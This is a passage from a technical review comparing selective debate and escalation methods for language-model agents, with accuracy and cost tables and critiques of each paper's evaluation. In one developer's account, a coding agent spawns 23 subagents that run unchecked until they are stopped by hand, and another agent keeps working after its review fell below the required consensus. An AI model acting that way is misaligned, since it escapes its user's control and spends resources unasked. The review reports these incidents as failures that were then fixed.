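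Skipping debate can prevent a right answer from being changed to a wrong one. One StrategyQA question asks whether a hundred thousand lolcats (captioned cat pictures) could fit on a first-generation iPhone, and the right answer is yes. In a debate with assigned sides, the first agent got it right, but its opponent objected that the operating system takes up space, and the moderator changed the answer to no. DOWN's first agent also answered yes, with a confidence score of 0.95, so DOWN skipped the debate and kept that answer.

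### A gain that debate can't explain

With Llama-3.3 70B on MuSR, DOWN averaged 1.02 calls per question. A debate adds five calls, so only about 3 of the 756 questions went to debate. But accuracy was 1.5 points higher than the single agent's, which is about 11 more right answers. Even if all three debates corrected a wrong answer, debate would not explain about eight of them. On StrategyQA, the same model had about three debates and five more right answers than the single agent.

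In discussing their results, Eo and colleagues credit selective debate and shared confidence scores, and don't address this discrepancy. One possible cause is that DOWN's first agent and the single agent had different prompts, but this can't be confirmed from the paper. The other models debated enough questions for debate to explain their gains, but whatever helped Llama without debate may have helped them too.

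A fair test of DOWN compares its final answers with the same agent's first answers. The paper does this for Llama-3.1 8B on StrategyQA, where the first answers were right 70.7% of the time and the full method's answers 71.2%. The full method got one more question right out of 229 and used about two and a half times as many calls.

### iMAD: looking for hesitation

In *iMAD*, Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026) make two objections to DOWN. The first is that tuning its threshold requires questions with known answers, which they argue breaks the usual rule of testing a method without access to the evaluation data. The second is that wrong answers can score high enough to skip debate. In their measurements, some wrong answers scored higher than right ones, and responses full of hedges and contradictions still got high scores.

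The paper's own trigger, iMAD, has the agent give an answer with its reasoning, write a counterargument, and then make a final choice with a confidence score for each side, all in a single response. A program extracts 41 features from the text, such as hedging words, contrast words, readability and counts of nouns and verbs. A small neural network combines these with the agent's confidence score, and debate starts if the result is below 0.7. Training used two question sets that weren't in the tests, and penalised overconfidence in wrong answers more than doubt about right ones.

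The tests used Gemini 2.0 Flash, another old model. The table gives accuracy and average tokens per question. "Debate" here means an exchange between agents with different roles.

| Questions | One agent | Always debate | DOWN at 0.8 | iMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medicine) | 76.6%, 653 | 81.9%, 4,034 | 79.2%, 1,161 | 82.0%, 1,300 |
| MMLU (professional exams) | 86.8%, 764 | 89.5%, 3,348 | 88.3%, 901 | 89.2%, 1,010 |
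| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 71.3%, 618 | 76.4%, 3,446 | 72.6%, 812 | 84.8%, 1,025 |
| OKVQA (images and outside knowledge) | 88.3%, 1,945 | 89.8%, 7,803 | 88.1%, 2,344 | 90.3%, 2,601 |
| VQA-v2 (images) | 77.5%, 2,245 | 81.0%, 8,796 | 78.6%, 3,262 | 81.3%, 3,489 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 86.0%, 1,720 | 89.4%, 6,777 | 87.0%, 2,519 | 90.8%, 2,893 |

iMAD beat DOWN on every set, but Fan and colleagues fixed DOWN's threshold at 0.8 instead of letting it choose one for each set. That is a fair picture of using DOWN without labelled questions, but it isn't the method Eo and colleagues tested. The large gain on GSM8K may also owe something to a weak starting point. Yoa and colleagues report 88.4% for a single agent with the same model on reworded versions of GSM8K problems.

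Fan and colleagues recorded what debate would have done to every answer, including those that skipped it, so one can work out the repair and damage rates:

| Questions | Share debated | Repair rate, all questions | Repair rate, debated ones | Damage rate, all questions | Damage rate, debated ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 13.5% | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| MMLU | 7.5% | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
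| GSM8K | 21.9% | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The repair and damage rates were both much higher among the questions iMAD chose to debate. The repair rate was high even though the network learned only whether answers were right, not whether debate could correct them. Debate would have repaired only about a third of the wrong answers that skipped it, so signs of hesitation seem to mark errors that are easier to correct. The damage rate was also high, but iMAD sent few right answers to debate. On GSM8K, these made up 3% of all questions, and debate spoiled nine in ten of them.

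This is another reason to measure both rates only on escalated plans. These records also show that all of iMAD's gain came from debate. On GSM8K, debate corrected 16.2% of the answers and changed 2.7% from right to wrong, which accounts for the whole 13.5-point rise.

On MMLU, iMAD missed about as many repairable errors as it caught. Fan and colleagues explain that wrong answers to short factual questions often sound fluent and show little hesitation. Plans could cause the same problem, since a migration plan, for example, is mostly confident instructions. The trigger that Verma, Gupta and colleagues describe in *SELENE* might help there. It checks for a mismatch between an agent's stated confidence and its word probabilities, and for answers that differ in meaning.

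### LASE: one leader and one supporter at a time

Yoa and colleagues call their selective method LASE. It examines only the tokens of the leader's final answer, so routine wording in the reasoning can't obscure a doubtful answer token. The leader asks for help if any answer token has a probability below one threshold or an entropy above another.

Help then comes in stages:

1. A devil's advocate attacks the solution, and the leader revises it.
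2. If the leader is still in doubt, a collaborator gives hints but not the answer, and the leader revises again.
3. If doubt remains, an expert adviser explains what the leader has missed.

The process stops as soon as the leader's doubt falls below the thresholds. The agents have different prompts and sampling settings but use the same model. The tests used Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini. The table shows accuracy and average tokens on three sets of mathematics problems.

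| Model and problems | One agent | Vote of seven | Full debate | LASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, MATH-500 | 80.0%, 700 | 86.4%, 5,200 | 74.8%, 11,800 | 87.2%, 1,100 |
| Gemini, hardest MATH problems | 55.7%, 1,000 | 56.7%, 7,400 | 56.0%, 20,300 | 57.1%, 1,800 |
| Gemini, GSM-Symbolic | 88.4%, 400 | 91.2%, 2,600 | 88.6%, 5,600 | 93.4%, 400 |
| GPT, MATH-500 | 73.0%, 1,000 | 73.8%, 7,300 | 73.8%, 16,100 | 74.2%, 1,800 |
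| GPT, hardest MATH problems | 79.8%, 1,600 | 84.7%, 11,700 | 86.4%, 29,100 | 86.6%, 2,600 |
| GPT, GSM-Symbolic | 94.4%, 300 | 94.8%, 2,400 | 93.2%, 5,900 | 94.8%, 500 |

LASE was usually about as accurate as the vote and used far fewer tokens. On MATH-500 with Gemini, it solved four more of the 500 problems than the vote did. GPT-4.1-mini's scores look odd because it did better on a set of only the hardest problems than on MATH-500, which comes from the same collection. Something other than difficulty, such as the way a program extracted and marked the answers, may have affected these scores.

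LASE relies on accuracy falling as the leader's doubt rises, and Yoa and colleagues tested this on 2,000 answers to MATH-500. Answers whose least likely token had a probability of at least 0.99 were right 85.5% of the time, while those with a token below 0.50 were right 50.9% of the time. The score therefore helps predict whether an answer is right, but about one in seven of the most confident answers was wrong, and none of those would get help under this trigger. Yoa and colleagues accept these misses to save tokens, and argue that supporters running on the same model would often confirm a confident mistake.

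Changing the threshold affected token use much more than accuracy. With GPT-4.1-mini on MATH-500, raising the probability threshold from 0.50 to 0.95 increased the share of problems that got help from 21% to 43%. Average token use rose from 1,800 to 3,100, but accuracy rose only from 74.1% to 75.1%, a gain of five problems.

Some answers stayed wrong even when the group found the mistake. The devil's advocate identified a flaw and the leader acknowledged it, but the leader couldn't do the algebra needed for a right answer. Llama-3-8B, a weaker model, needed much more help. LASE raised its accuracy from 25.7% to 32.9% but used over four times as many tokens as a single agent. Full debate lowered its accuracy to 24.1%.

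The comparisons don't include a leader that revises its own work with the same number of tokens, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempts. Eo and colleagues tested self-revision in their experiments on DOWN, and six calls of it usually lowered accuracy. Self-revision would still be worth testing with LASE's prompts, because telling a single agent to attack a solution may also help.

### CascadeDebate: groups between small and large models

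A cascade sends a question to a cheap model first and passes it to a more expensive one if the cheap model's confidence is low. *CascadeDebate* (Chang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) adds a group of agents before each handover. A small model answers alone, then four agents built on it answer, then a large model, then four agents built on that, and finally a person. The process stops at the first stage whose confidence passes its threshold.

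Each agent gets a role, such as clinical expert or safety reviewer, and answers separately, without debating the others despite the method's name. The system takes the majority answer. Its confidence score is the share of agents that agree, corrected using 100 past questions.

The "large" models had three billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The table shows some of the results, in percent. The standard cascade has the same models and the person but no groups.

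| Models and questions | Small, alone | Four small | Large, alone | Four large | Standard cascade | CascadeDebate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, MedQA | 34.2 | 35.1 | 60.9 | 64.0 | 68.2 | 86.4 |
| Llama-3.2, MMLU | 44.2 | 47.6 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 67.7 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5, MedQA | 34.4 | 36.9 | 40.9 | 41.4 | 52.7 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5, ARC-Challenge (science) | 71.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 84.4 | 89.8 | 85.8 |

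The tests that found very large gains on MedQA assume that the person at the end is always right. No Qwen stage got more than 41.4% of the MedQA questions right by itself. If the models had been right on 60% of the questions they kept, the person would have had to answer 38% of all questions for the total to reach 75.2%. The groups' own contribution is easier to see by comparing a single model with four agents, which scored between 0.5 and 3.4 points higher on these four sets.

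Most of the advantage depends on how the system learns its thresholds. They start at 0.6 and change as right answers come in, to reduce a weighted sum of errors and costs. If the stated costs enter that sum at face value, a wrong answer adds 1 and a question to the person adds 0.000001, so reducing the sum does almost nothing to limit questions. Chang and colleagues report that with all thresholds fixed at 0.6, the Llama version got 59.7% right on MedQA, slightly less than the large model alone. The same was true on the other four question sets.

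The published procedure also learns from whether each answer was right, including answers that no person has checked. A company wouldn't have that information for plans that the system changed or never ran. The Llama version cost 13 to 17 times as much as the small model alone on the four sets for which the paper gives this figure.

### One developer's system for reviewing decisions

Crosley (2026), in *Multi-Agent Deliberation*, describes a system he built for his own programming work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The system is closer to plan review than the question-answering tests are, because its agents assess proposals such as a database design or a deployment strategy. When the agent's confidence in a decision is below 0.70, which happens for about 10% of decisions, several agents with different roles research it separately and then score the options.

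Crosley's confidence score combines four ratings, for ambiguity, complexity, stakes and dependence on context, so it doesn't estimate the chance of success. A safe plan with high stakes can get the same score as a doubtful plan with low stakes. Because the score mixes doubt with stakes, past outcomes can't be used to calibrate it. Crosley says the score falls below 0.70 only if several of the ratings are high. By that rule, a simple, clear instruction to delete the old tables could skip review because only its stakes are high, although he reports that irreversible deployments consistently trigger review.

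In February 2026, Crosley asked his agent to look into improving part of his setup. The agent rated its confidence at 0.58 and started three research agents, which started more. After seven minutes, 23 agents were running and had used $4.80 of credit, with no sign of finishing, so he stopped them by hand. All 23 had agreed that the setup needed improving, but none had checked whether the task was well defined. His system limited the number of generations of agents, but not how many agents each one could start. He then capped each parent at 12 active agents.

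He made other changes after smaller failures. Agents' long written rebuttals became repetitive after the first round, so agents now grade each option on five criteria, which cut cost and time by about 60%. In another case, a group's final consensus score was 0.52, below the required 0.70, but the agent kept working for 20 minutes until a check at the end of the session caught the problem. The check now runs as soon as the review ends. The required consensus score also depends on the subject, from 0.50 for documentation to 0.85 for security. It is better to account for stakes in this threshold than in the confidence score, because that changes how much agreement is required without changing what the confidence score means.

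Crosley estimates that a review by three agents costs $0.68–0.90 and takes 30 to 60 seconds, and that a review by ten agents costs $2.25–3.00. His 141 software tests check that the system follows its own rules. He gives examples of faults that a second agent found, but does not compare success rates with and without review.

### The five systems side by side

The gains in the table are percentage points over a single agent. They aren't comparable across rows, because the systems used different models and questions.

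| System | Task | Trigger | Source of the threshold | Gain | Cost | Judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOWN, Eo and colleagues | Reasoning questions | Low average token probability | Best of three candidates, apparently on the test questions | −0.7 to +2.7 | 1.0 to 3.2 calls, against 6 for full debate | Answers |
| iMAD, Fan and colleagues | Text and image questions | Signs of hesitation in a self-critique | Separate validation data | +2.0 to +13.5 | 1.3 to 2.0 times one agent's tokens | Answers |
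| LASE, Yoa and colleagues | Mathematics problems, with the two main models | A doubtful token in the final answer | Fixed values, with little effect on accuracy when varied | +0.4 to +7.2 | 1.0 to 1.8 times one agent's tokens | Answers |
| CascadeDebate, Chang and colleagues | Science, medical and general questions | Low confidence or weak agreement | Learned from right answers during the test | −1.4 to +34.3 over the large model, including the person's answers | 13 to 17 times the small model's cost, with Llama | Answers |
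| Crosley's system | Programming decisions | Ambiguity, complexity, stakes and context combined | Set by the developer at 0.70 | Not measured | About $0.68 to $3.00 per review, estimated | Proposals and plans |

### Escalation while an agent works

Tests on agent tasks are closer to the database migration, but the work below uses doubt to decide when an agent needs tools or the user's help, not a group of agents. Lin and colleagues describe UALA, an agent that answers directly if its confidence passes a threshold derived from a small calibration set, and otherwise uses tools. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) reviews methods for deciding whether an agent should call a tool or ask the user to clarify the request.

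*WebUncertainty* (2026) applies the idea to planning on websites. The agent uses its doubt about the task to choose between dividing it into explicit subtasks and proceeding one step at a time, and uses its doubt about the next action to guide a search among alternatives. With GPT-4 Turbo, an old model, the agent completed 46.9% of the tasks in WebArena, a test on simulated websites, compared with 43.1% for the strongest earlier agent in the comparison. No group reviews the plan, so the result supports using doubt to change how an agent plans, but doesn't support sending the plan to other agents.

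In *LEASH* (2026), a weak agent operates a computer and hands the task to a stronger one when it gets stuck. In one case, the weak agent spent 23 steps looking for a LibreOffice extension without installing it. The strong agent took over at step 24, switched to the command line and installed it. In another, the weak agent kept opening and closing photos until the handover at step 8. The strong agent then selected them from the keyboard and created the required archive in 27 actions. In both cases, a single, more capable agent took a different approach after the first had visibly failed to make progress. A group that reads a plan before the run doesn't have that evidence and would have to predict from the text that the first approach would stall.
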